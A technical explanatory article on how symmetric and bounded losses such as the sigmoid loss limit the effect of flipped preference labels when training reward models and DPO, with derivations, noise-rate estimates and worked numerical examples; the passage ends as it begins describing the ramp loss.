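# Symmetric and bounded losses for learning from noisy preference labels

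## What does a preference loss measure, and what counts as a wrong label?

Symmetric and bounded losses are training objectives that limit the harm a wrong label can do to a machine-learning model. A loss is a number computed for each training example. It is high when the model's output fits the label badly, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average. Researchers first studied these losses for classification tasks such as sorting images, where large datasets almost always contain some mislabelled examples. Since about 2024, several groups have applied them to preference data, which records which of two answers somebody judged better. Developers train language models on this data to make the models' answers more helpful and less harmful. They usually use the logistic loss, which gives the most weight to pairs whose label contradicts the model, and some of those labels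 are wrong.

### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking one response as better. The label may come from a paid annotator, a user of a chat service or another language model. It records which response was preferred, but not how strongly.

To get from labels to scores, developers need some assumption about how labels arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, its reward, and the chance that response a beats response b depends only on the difference:

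P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so the model determines only the differences between rewards.

For a recorded pair, the reward margin z is the reward of the response labelled better minus the reward of the one labelled worse. It is negative when the model contradicts the label. Under Bradley-Terry the recorded label had probability σ(z). Maximum likelihood, the usual statistical recipe, looks for the rewards that make all the recorded labels together as probable as possible, which for independent labels means maximising the product of the σ(z) terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns the maximum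 into a minimum. Each pair then contributes

−log σ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)).

This is the logistic loss. It measures how improbable the recorded label is given the current rewards, regardless of whether the label is correct.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a separate reward model with this loss and then tunes the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, merges the two steps. The tuning problem has a solution that one can write down: the best model gives each response y a probability π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

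r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the margin. This leaves the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, which DPO substitutes for r in the logistic loss. Training normally starts from the reference model itself, so every margin starts at zero. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has to change by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000 by our calculation, before the margin reaches 1. Small changes at each token can produce a shift this large because they multiply over a response, which can run to hundreds of tokens.

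### Preference learning as classification

A preference loss doesn't have to use the logistic function. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward modelling as binary classification. The input is a pair (a, b), the label is +1 if a was preferred and −1 if b was, and the classifier's score is r(a) − r(b). The margin z is the label times the score. A function ℓ(z) can serve as the loss if it slopes downwards at zero, so that training pushes margins towards positive values. Several published methods differ mainly in their choice of ℓ. DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), and IPO (identity preference optimization) the squared loss (z − 1)².

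Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define a model's error by the simpler 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the margin is zero or negative and 0 when it is positive. Its average over new pairs is the share that the model ranks wrongly, which is usually what a developer ultimately wants to reduce. The 0-1 loss is flat everywhere except at the jump, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow and uses the other losses instead. The values below, calculated for this reference, show how those losses differ.

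| Reward margin z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry probability of the label | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 0-1 loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic loss | 3.05 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Hinge loss | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared loss | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

At negative margins, where the model contradicts the label, the 0-1 loss stays at 1 while the others grow without limit. As the margin increases, the hinge loss reaches zero at a margin of 1 and stays there, the logistic loss keeps falling but never reaches zero, and the squared loss falls and then rises again. Symmetric losses also satisfy a condition that relates the loss at each negative margin to the loss at the corresponding positive margin.

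Once the task is treated as classification, it no longer requires the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues point out that it still assumes each response has a single score, so all responses must be rankable from worst to best. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no reward function can represent those preferences. The meaning of the learned reward also depends on the loss. When Bradley-Terry holds, minimising the logistic loss recovers the true reward up to a constant, whereas minimising the squared loss recovers the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn rival.

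### What people call noise

The flip rate ε is the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the correct one. This definition assumes that there is a correct label, but the literature is less clear about what makes a label correct than its formulas suggest.

When two responses are nearly equal in quality, Bradley-Terry predicts that the slightly worse one will win almost half of the comparisons. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, count those wins as noise, because they treat a large reward model's ranking as the truth and call any label that contradicts it noisy. One of their simulated annotators follows Bradley-Terry with the reward difference divided by a temperature γ, where γ = 1 is the plain model. On summaries of Reddit posts, γ = 0.9 gave a noise rate of 20% and γ = 1.25 gave 25%.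 On dialogue, γ = 0.75 gave 25% and γ = 1.06 gave 30%. So if we take the reward model's scale at face value, an annotator who followed Bradley-Terry exactly would be counted as 20–25% noisy on the summaries and 25–30% noisy on dialogue.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, define a wrong label differently. In their model, a label is first drawn from a preference probability, and an error may then reverse it. Only the reversal counts as a flip, so a label is still clean if the draw favors the slightly less preferred response in a close comparison. The proofs about symmetric losses use "flip rate" to mean the rate of these reversals. Im and Li also distinguish the two cases, calling data "mislabeled" when each label is reversed with probability ε and "uncertain" when the label itself is drawn from a Bradley-Terry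 model.

People can also disagree without either being wrong. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one user likes a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long. A single reward has to match one user's preference or fall somewhere between the two.

These cases can produce identical data. Suppose that 90% of careful annotators would prefer response a, and that slips reverse a fifth of all labels. Then a wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. The result would be the same if there were no slips and the pair were closer, with a winning 74% of the time, or if 74% of the population firmly preferred the style of a and 26% firmly disliked it. (These figures, too, were calculated for this reference.) Repeated labels from the same people would help to distinguish the cases, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the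 available datasets typically hold only the prompt, the responses and one pairwise label, and that standard practice treats disagreement as random variation around one fixed preference.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) also suggest that an annotator may have had no preference to record. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They concede that choosing between two concrete responses, when one is clearly better, is easier than many of these tasks. Their evidence is most relevant to value-laden judgements.

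The most important mathematical distinction among outright errors is whether the error rate depends on the content of the pair. It does not for random flips, also called symmetric or uniform noise, which *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines as having the same error rate for every input and true label. A person who occasionally clicks the wrong button produces nearly this kind of noise. Most experiments add it artificially. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for instance, takes a public dataset and independently swaps the two responses in each pair with a probability of 5, 10, 20 or 30%. It does not correct the original labels, so even the run with no added flips contains any errors already in the dataset.

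With content-dependent noise, errors are more likely on some pairs than on others. A common example is a judge that favors longer answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and pasted the reworded items in front of the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each judged the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. These errors all favor the padded answer, so collecting more labels from the same judge does not average them out.

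### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

Papers on robust preference learning often open by stating that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. How much the noise matters depends on where in that range the true rate lies. Gao and colleagues measured a tuned model's win rate, which is how often its answers beat those of the model it started from. Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

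The figure appears in Gao and colleagues' abstract, and their evidence is a table of rates collected from earlier work. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, repeat it with seven citations, which looks like broad support. One of the seven is Gao and colleagues, and the other six are works that Gao and colleagues' table already lists. The table mixes three kinds of measurement:

| Who or what gave the label | Compared with | Disagreement |
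|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | Other human labellers | MT-bench 19–37% |
| AI judges | Human labels | MT-bench 15–34%; Reddit summaries 22%; Chatbot Arena 22–36%; Anthropic's dialogue data about 30%; Meta's data over 41% |
| Reward models | Human labels | Reddit summaries 21–27%; Stanford Human Preferences 26%; WebGPT 35%; Meta's data 36–37% |

Only the first row directly concerns noise in human labels, and it is based on one experiment. When a reward model disagrees with human labels 26% of the time, the model may be wrong, the labels may be wrong, or the responses in each pair may be close in quality.

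Gao and colleagues say that 19–37% of preferences from crowd workers are noisy. But Zheng and colleagues report agreement among 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom they consider more skilled than crowd workers. Two labellers picked at random agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner and 63% when ties counted as votes. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives the 19% and 37%. The 37% includes cases where one person saw a winner and the other a tie, which can't occur in a dataset that records only winners.

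Even the 19% is a rate of disagreement between two people, which is larger than the error rate of either. If both slip independently at rate ε, they disagree at rate 2ε(1 − ε), so 19% corresponds to a flip rate of about 11%. Or there may be no slips at all. If about 89% of people prefer one response in each pair and everyone labels faithfully, two random people disagree just as often. (Both calculations are made for this reference.)

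Newer estimates come from software. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when it disagrees with the predictions of a trained classifier, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 38.97% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) and 47.77% of Stanford Human Preferences. Differences in carelessness are unlikely to explain so wide a range. A classifier that can barely predict the labels will disagree with nearly half of them, whether they are wrong or just hard to predict, and this seems to be what happened with Stanford Human Preferences. For HH-RLHF, Im and Li cite earlier work that puts the noise above 25%, and a loss called Hölder-DPO produces another estimate as a by-product of training.

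In simulated robot control, unlike in language data, preference labels can be checked against the true reward because it is programmed into the task. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% and 55% of the labels contradict this reward in two sets of human comparisons of a robot hand manipulating a pen. Labels chosen by coin toss would contradict it about 50% of the time. Random mistakes could push the rate above that only if annotators made them more often than not, so it is more likely that the annotators were judging by something other than the programmed reward.

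## Why do confidently wrong pairs dominate the logistic loss, and when does that do harm?

Training on a preference pair changes the model's parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss at that pair's margin. Differentiating the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−z)) with respect to z gives

−exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z)) = −1/(1 + exp(z)) = −σ(−z).

The slope is negative, so training raises the margin. Its size, σ(−z), is the gradient weight. This equals 1 − σ(z), the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the recorded label. The weight is 0.05 when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 95%, and 0.95 when it gives 5%.

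The full gradient is this weight times the gradient of the margin itself. For DPO, with y₁ labelled better than y₂ and r standing for the implicit reward, Liang and colleagues write it as

−β · σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)) · ∇ log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)).

The last factor depends on the two responses, so pairs with the same weight can still move the parameters by different amounts. But only the weight depends on whether the model agrees with the label.

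### Why the dominance is relative

The logistic loss has no upper limit, but its gradient weight never exceeds 1. At a margin of −4, the loss is 4.02 and the weight is 0.982. At −8, the loss is 8.00 and the weight is 0.9997. Since DPO starts from margins of zero, every weight begins at 0.5, so the weight on a wrong label can at most double, however negative its margin becomes.

The weights of correctly labelled pairs change far more. Once the model has learned to rank such a pair with a margin of 4, the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, a factor of about 28. This drop is the main reason wrongly labelled pairs come to dominate the loss.

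Suppose random flips reverse 20% of the labels, and the model puts the better response ahead by m in every pair. Correctly labelled pairs then have margin m, and flipped pairs have margin −m. Each group's total pull is its weight multiplied by its share of the pairs (calculated for this reference).

| Lead of the better response, m | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of correct labels, 0.8 × σ(−m) | 0.400 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.095 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
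| Pull of flipped labels, 0.2 × σ(m) | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| Flipped pull divided by correct pull | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.8 | 14 | 101 |

At the start, correct labels pull four times as hard as flipped ones because there are four times as many. At a lead of 4, correct labels contribute 0.8 × 0.018 = 0.014. Flipped labels contribute 0.2 × 0.982 = 0.196, about 14 times as much, so a fifth of the data supplies 93% of the pull. The total pull also falls, from 0.5 to 0.21, but this offers little protection in practice. Common optimizers such as AdamW divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the proportions matter more than the total.

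The two groups pull in opposite directions, since raising the margin of a flipped pair means lowering the lead of the better response. They balance when 0.8 × σ(−m) = 0.2 × σ(m). Because σ(m)/σ(−m) = exp(m), the solution is

m = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

Correct labels outweigh flipped ones below this lead, so the lead grows, and the reverse happens above it. A model trained on many similar pairs would therefore not settle at a lead of 4. The balance point falls as noise increases, from 2.20 with 10% flips to 0.85 with 30% and 0.41 with 40%.

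At a margin of 1.39, the model gives the better response a probability of 80%, which is how often that response wins in the recorded data. Maximum likelihood is supposed to produce this match. The strong pull of the flipped labels at large margins keeps the model from predicting 98% when the recorded rate is 80%.

### A wrong label and a wrong model look the same

The gradient weight depends only on z. A pair with z = −4 has a weight of 0.982 whether the annotator clicked the wrong button or the annotator was right and the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order. In the second case, a large weight is useful because it concentrates training on the model's mistakes.

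Which case is more common depends on how good the model already is. With 20% random flips, a model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly will disagree with 38% of the recorded labels. Of those labels, 37% are wrong and 63% are right, so emphasizing the disagreements does more good than harm. When the model ranks 95% of pairs correctly, 83% of the labels it contradicts are wrong. (These figures, calculated for this reference, assume that the model is no more likely to be mistaken on flipped pairs than on others.)

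Liang and colleagues call DPO's weighting "aggressive" and warn that it amplifies the effect of wrong labels, but they say it may help when the data are clean. A loss that gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, such as the sigmoid loss, reduces the effect of wrong labels, but it also reduces the effect of correct labels that would fix the model's mistakes.

### What random flips do to the best possible fit

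Liang and colleagues state the case against the logistic loss in two theorems about DPO. Let P be the Bradley-Terry probability that response a beats response b. With flip rate ε, the dataset records a as the winner with probability

P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = P + (1 − 2P)ε.

A model that minimizes the logistic loss and can fit each pair separately reproduces this recorded frequency. By their Theorem 3.2, the learned probability therefore moves from P to P + (1 − 2P)ε, a shift of 2ε|P − ½|. In the earlier example of a 90% preference and 20% flips, the model learns the recorded 74%. Because the shift grows in proportion to the flip rate, they conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant.

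Theorem 3.3 concerns finding the wrong labels. Many cleaning methods discard the pairs with the highest loss, and this works only if flipped pairs really have a higher loss than clean ones. Take 30% flips and two pairs in which the better response would win 60% of the time. By the first theorem, the ideal model gives the better response 54%. A correct label then has a probability of 54% and a flipped one 46%, which is a gap of 8 points. If training is unfinished and the model is off by 4 points on each pair, in unlucky directions, the gap vanishes. To guarantee that the flipped pair has the higher loss, the model must be within 4 points of its optimum on both pairs. The general limit is

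(1 − 2ε)/2 · (P₁ + P₂ − 1),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the correct labels in the two pairs.

This example is hard largely because the responses are so close. With the same 60% preferences and no flips in the rest of the data, the limit would still be only 10 points. With 90% preferences and 20% flips, it is 24 points. The limit is also a worst-case guarantee, so a model that exceeds it can still give most flipped pairs a higher loss.

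Neither theorem shows that the model learns to prefer the wrong response. Rearranging Theorem 3.2 gives a learned probability of ½ + (1 − 2ε)(P − ½), which is on the same side of ½ as P whenever ε < ½. Random flips at such rates leave the majority label correct, so a model that matches the recorded frequencies still ranks the better response first.

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove a general version of this in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. A loss is classification-calibrated if its exact minimizer always picks the more probable label, as is true of the logistic loss. They show that any such loss gives the same classification accuracy with random flips as without them if the model can represent every function and the data are unlimited. They call a method robust if noise leaves its accuracy unchanged. The logistic loss is robust in this sense, but not in the sense used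 by Liang and colleagues, who require the noise to leave the probabilities unchanged.

Label flips shrink the margins, large ones most. By our calculation, with 20% flips, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.57, a margin of 2 becomes 0.99, and a margin of 4 becomes 1.32. The result never exceeds 1.39, however large the true margin is.

This uneven shrinkage can also put responses in the wrong order, a problem the general result doesn't cover. A reward model gives every response a single score, so it can't choose each pair's margin freely. In an example constructed for this reference, four responses have true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 5. Annotators compare 2 with 0, 4 with 2, and 5 with 0, each a huge number of times, and 20% of their labels flip. The learned margin is 0.99 for each of the first two comparisons and 1.36 for the third, so the learned rewards are 0, 0.99, 1.97 and 1.36. The model orders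 every compared pair correctly but ranks the best response below the second best, a pair that nobody compared. If annotators had compared every pair equally often, the order would have survived, because the logistic fit then ranks responses by their share of wins and uniform flips don't change that ranking.

Apart from such cases, random flips do real harm only if the model is too simple or the data are limited, either of which violates one of the two conditions in van Rooyen and colleagues' result.

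### When the model is too simple

The best-known negative result comes from research on boosting, a family of algorithms that combine many simple classifiers into a weighted vote. AdaBoost, an early and popular version, gives each example with margin z a weight of exp(−z), which is about 55 at a margin of −4 and has no upper limit. It often did badly on noisy data, and researchers usually blamed this weighting. They proposed alternatives, some specifically to handle noise better. One alternative was LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss.

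Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that a gentler weighting isn't enough. Their theorem covers every loss that is convex and smooth, never rises, slopes downward at zero, and approaches zero as the margin grows, which includes the logistic loss. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, they construct four examples that a linear rule classifies perfectly. Training on these examples with labels randomly flipped at that rate produces a classifier that gets two of the four wrong.

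Long and Servedio's examples have two features each. We can read each example as a preference pair whose features are the differences in accuracy and in politeness between the better and the worse response. The reward is a weighted sum of the two qualities, so a pair's margin is the accuracy weight times the first difference plus the politeness weight times the second. The construction has one small free parameter, which Long and Servedio adjust to suit the loss and the flip rate. For the logistic loss with 20% flips, a value of 0.05 works. We calculated the numerical solution below for this reference.

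| Pair | Accuracy difference | Politeness difference | Margin after training with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear-cut pair | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 each |
| One polite pair | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The better response is more accurate in all four pairs, so a reward that counts only accuracy ranks every pair correctly. Without flipped labels, training easily finds a correct ranking and can keep raising the accuracy weight. At a weight of 100, even the smallest margin is 5.

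Flips on the clear-cut pair prevent this. At an accuracy weight of 100, each flipped copy of that pair would have a margin of −100 and a loss of about 100. The pair's balance point is 1.39, so the accuracy weight has to stay near that value. But at a weight of 1.39, the other three pairs have margins of only 0.07, far below their balance point, so their correct labels still pull harder than their flipped ones.

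Increasing the politeness weight is the most efficient way to raise those margins overall. Each unit raises the margin of the polite pair by 0.25 and lowers the margin of each of the two identical pairs by 0.05. At first all three pairs have nearly the same gradient weight, so the increase of 0.25 outweighs the combined decrease of 0.10, and the politeness weight grows. It stops growing when the polite pair is so close to its balance point that its effect on the politeness weight only cancels the opposite effect of the two identical pairs. By then the accuracy weight is 1.64 and the politeness weight is 2.60. The model now prefers the more polite response in both identical pairs, even though the less polite one is better, so it ranks two of the four pairs wrongly.

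The unbounded loss does matter here, because a linear model can't lower its confidence on the clear-cut pair without also lowering it on the others. Long and Servedio describe the result as a forced choice between many errors that each add a little loss and a few that each add a lot. A model that could fit any function would avoid this choice by giving every pair the same low confidence. With 20% of labels flipped, that means a margin of 1.39 on every pair, with all four pairs in the right order.

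Stopping early does not prevent the failure in general. Long and Servedio rotate the four examples so that the first round of boosting reaches the harmful solution. They also use a different set of examples to show that a fixed limit on the total size of the weights fails. When the margins are small enough, the loss is almost a straight line, so widening the margin of a correctly ranked example lowers the loss about as much as an equal improvement to an incorrectly ranked one. The same argument holds without any flipped labels, so this part of the theorem is more about the limit on the weights than about noise.

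They also tested a larger version, with 21 binary features, 4,000 examples per dataset and 10% of the labels flipped. A simple majority vote over the features classifies every unflipped example correctly. Averaged over 100 datasets, the training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss is linear for negative margins. Even if those errors were measured against the flipped labels, the majority vote's error would be only about 10%. The data therefore contain enough information to classify well, and boosting algorithms that sort examples through a branching structure provably recover it.

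How far this applies to language models depends on which parameters the developer trains. A reward model usually computes its score as a linear function of the features in the network's last layer. If the developer trains only that final step and freezes the rest, the model is linear and the theorem applies. If the developer trains the whole network, the features can change too, and the model comes closer to the unrestricted case. The theorem is about the worst possible data, and it doesn't establish how often real preference pairs resemble the four examples. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that avoiding the problem with a richer class of models requires more data.

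### When the model memorizes its labels

The balance at 1.39 assumes that each flipped pair has four others like it with correct labels. A real dataset typically contains each pair once, with one label, so correct labels counteract a flipped one only to the extent that the model treats different pairs alike. A large network can learn features specific to a single example and use them to fit a wrong label without changing its ranking of other pairs very much.

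Training for several epochs, or passes over the data, encourages the model to fit wrong labels. Once it has learned the general pattern, most correct labels have small weights in the gradient, while the flipped ones still have weights near 1. Further training therefore concentrates on the labels that contradict the pattern. Because all pairs share the same parameters, the changes that fit a wrong label can also worsen the model's behaviour on new prompts. That behaviour would hardly suffer if the model could memorize each wrong label in isolation.

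Liang and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B to summarize Reddit posts, with 0, 20 or 40% of the labels flipped, and measured how the results changed from epoch to epoch. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the preferred summaries in the dataset. With 20% flips, Mistral's win rate fell from 56.8% after the first epoch to 48.6% after the third, and Llama's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. With no added flips, Llama's win rate rose from 49.0% after one epoch to 53.6% after two.

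At 40% flips, win rates changed little between the second and third epochs. Mistral's went from 44.4% to 44.6%, and Llama's from 35.2% to 33.6%. Liang and colleagues report that, at both noise levels, the second and third epochs were generally worse than the first.

The contrast with Llama's clean run suggests that the extra epochs do harm because of the flips, not merely because DPO ran for too long. But each setting has only one win rate, with no error bars, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Mistral's drop of more than eight points is the strongest evidence.

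Win rates are also only indirect evidence that the model memorized anything, and the losses on the training pairs are more informative. Liang and colleagues found that Llama's DPO losses on flipped and clean pairs had similar distributions, and that the gap narrowed from the first epoch to the second. A model that was fitting the wrong labels would produce this pattern. But they calculated the second set of losses using the model from the end of the first epoch as the reference, so those losses reflect only changes during the second epoch. This change of reference may explain part of the narrowing.

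Repetition can't explain all of the damage either. After a single epoch, when Llama had seen each pair only once, its win rate was already 6.6 points lower with 20% flips than with none. Flipped labels probably also do harm by cancelling part of the pull from correct ones. At a margin of zero, the net pull is 0.5 × (1 − 2ε), which for 20% flips is 60% of the pull of clean data. The model therefore learns more slowly, and each batch is a less reliable guide to the right direction. For close pairs, a standard calculation shows that the number of labels needed to detect a given preference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so 20% flips multiply the requirement by 2.8 and 40% flips by 25. This increase applies to any loss that learns from the same labels, whatever its shape.

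### How much noise can short training runs tolerate?

Developers often train for only an epoch or so, which limits both memorization and the growth of margins. Im and Li derive a guarantee for such training. They assume that the model's internal representations of the prompts cluster around two directions on a sphere, with a different single-token response correct for each cluster. They checked the clustering assumption on Llama-3.1-8B, using datasets of statements that test a model's stated attitudes. The representations had nearly equal lengths, and their average cosine similarity to the centre of their own cluster was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical directions.

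Let N be the number of training pairs, d the dimension of the representations and k a measure of how tightly they cluster. If the two clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the trained model ranks at most a share

c · exp(−dk²/(5(2 + k)))

of new pairs wrongly, for every flip rate up to

½ − C · ((2 + k)/k) · √(log N / N),

where c and C are constants. The first expression doesn't contain the flip rate. Noise has no effect on the guaranteed error until it reaches the limit in the second expression, and that limit approaches one half as the dataset grows. Apart from the logarithm, it also implies that the number of pairs must grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)², in line with the calculation above.

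The guarantee depends heavily on how well the data cluster. With d = 4,096, the dimension of the Llama model, the exponential factor is about 0.0000003 for k = 0.2 but 0.37 for k = 0.05 (calculated for this reference). Im and Li find that keeping the model's error low takes far more data when the clusters are loose or the flip rate is high.

The same bound holds for DPO, IPO and SLiC, although their losses treat large negative margins very differently. This is because Im and Li consider only a limited number of steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. Margins are then still close to zero, where all of these losses slope downward and the logistic weights are all near 0.5, so the wrong labels have not yet come to dominate. The theorem therefore supports the view that the logistic loss copes well with random flips in a short run, but it doesn't cover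 longer training, when the weights on correctly labelled pairs shrink.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a much larger experiment on how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons used to train it. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards and used them to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, also for a single pass, using the ordinary pairwise logistic loss. To measure the benefit, they used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a new prompt and looked up the true reward of the chosen response.

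In the noisy version of the experiment, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The gain in true reward still grew with the number of comparisons M, roughly as √log M, as it did without noise. For the smallest model, this curve explained 95.1% of the variation with noisy labels and 99.2% with noiseless ones. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 96.3% and 98.9%.

These numbers describe the shape of the curve, not its height. Aouad and colleagues fitted a separate starting point and slope in each setting, so the curve could fit closely even if noisy labels yielded a much smaller gain at every dataset size.

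The noise also suited the logistic loss. Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model rather than reversing labels at a uniform rate, so disagreements fell mostly on close pairs. A response with a true advantage of 4 lost only 1.8% of the time, compared with 20% or more if random flips had reversed a fifth of all labels. Under Bradley-Terry noise, the logistic loss is the correct likelihood, and the pulls of the two possible labels balance exactly at the true margin, since σ(z) × σ(−z) is the same for both. The experiment is good evidence that a disagreement rate of one third doesn't by itself stop a reward model from improving with more data, but it contains few of the confidently wrong pairs that the case against the logistic loss depends on.

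## How does a symmetric loss cancel random flips?

With the logistic loss, a flipped copy of a confidently ranked pair pulls far harder than a correct copy. A symmetric loss gives both copies the same weight. A loss ℓ is symmetric if there is a constant K such that, for every margin z,

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K.

Reversing a label changes the sign of the margin, so the two terms are the loss for a label and the loss for its opposite. One example is the sigmoid loss,

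ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(z)) = σ(−z).

For the sigmoid loss, the two terms are σ(−z) and σ(z), which always add up to 1. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 95%, the sigmoid loss is 0.05, and reversing the label would make it 0.95. The logistic loss would be 0.05 for the recorded label and 3.00 for the reversed one, and the sum of the two grows as the model becomes more confident.

### The proof

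Take any reward model, and let L be its average loss on the correct labels. Now suppose that each label flips with the same probability ε. A flip replaces ℓ(z) with ℓ(−z), which equals K − ℓ(z), so the expected loss on the recorded labels is

(1 − ε)L + ε(K − L)
= L − 2εL + εK
= (1 − 2ε)L + εK.

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry proved this for classification in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014). The flips multiply every model's loss by the same factor and add the same constant. The factor is positive when ε is below one half, so the model with the lowest loss on correct labels also has the lowest expected loss on the recorded ones. For example, with 20% flips and K = 1, a loss of 0.10 becomes 0.26 and a loss of 0.30 becomes 0.38. The developer doesn't need to know ε, because the models' ranking is the same for every flip rate below one half.

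The argument also works for any type of model. Classification-calibrated losses in general are robust only if the model can represent every function, and Long and Servedio's four pairs show how the logistic loss can fail when it can't. The table below returns to those pairs and compares two rewards. One counts only accuracy, with a weight of 100, and the other is the solution that the logistic loss reaches with 20% flips. (We calculated the average losses for this reference.)

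| | Accuracy only | Logistic solution |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Logistic loss, correct labels | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Logistic loss, 20% flips | 5.76 | 0.62 |
| Sigmoid loss, correct labels | 0.005 | 0.38 |
| Sigmoid loss, 20% flips | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Without flips, both losses are lower for the reward that ranks every pair correctly. Adding flips makes the logistic loss lower for the worse reward, but the sigmoid loss is still lower for the better one.

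The symmetry condition doesn't guarantee that a loss is useful. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a loss that is zero everywhere satisfies it but teaches the model nothing. The theorem shows only that a model trained on flipped labels will be as good as one trained on correct labels with the same loss.

### Equal weights for a pair and its flipped copy

Differentiating the symmetry condition gives ℓ′(z) − ℓ′(−z) = 0, so the slope is the same at z and −z. If the model scores the better response higher by m, a correct label has margin m and a flipped label has margin −m, so both have the same gradient weight. The total weight of the correct labels is then (1 − ε)/ε times that of the flipped ones, whatever m is. This ratio is 9 to 1 with 10% flips, 4 to 1 with 20% and 1.5 to 1 with 40%.

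For the sigmoid loss, the gradient weight is σ(z) × σ(−z). With 20% flips and a lead of 4, correct labels contribute 0.8 × 0.0177 = 0.014 and flipped labels 0.2 × 0.0177 = 0.0035. With the logistic loss, the figures were 0.014 and 0.196, a ratio of 1 to 14. The sigmoid loss therefore cuts the flipped labels' contribution to about a fiftieth while leaving that of the correct labels about the same.

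The expected loss on recorded labels is (1 − 2ε)L plus a constant, so throughout training its gradient is 1 − 2ε times the gradient for correct labels. On average, flips slow training down without changing its direction. This holds even if gradient descent never finds the best model, which can happen because the sigmoid loss isn't convex. Flips still make individual batches less reliable, as with any loss.

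Correct labels outweigh flipped ones at every margin, so there is no balance point like the logistic loss's 1.39. If the model can set a pair's margin freely, the expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) derives the same result for classification, with the minimum at plus or minus infinity. The margins therefore no longer match the frequencies in the data. Training pushes both a response that wins 80% of recorded comparisons and one that wins 99% towards a probability of 100%.

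### The sigmoid and ramp losses

The ramp loss is a simpler symmetric loss made of three straight pieces:

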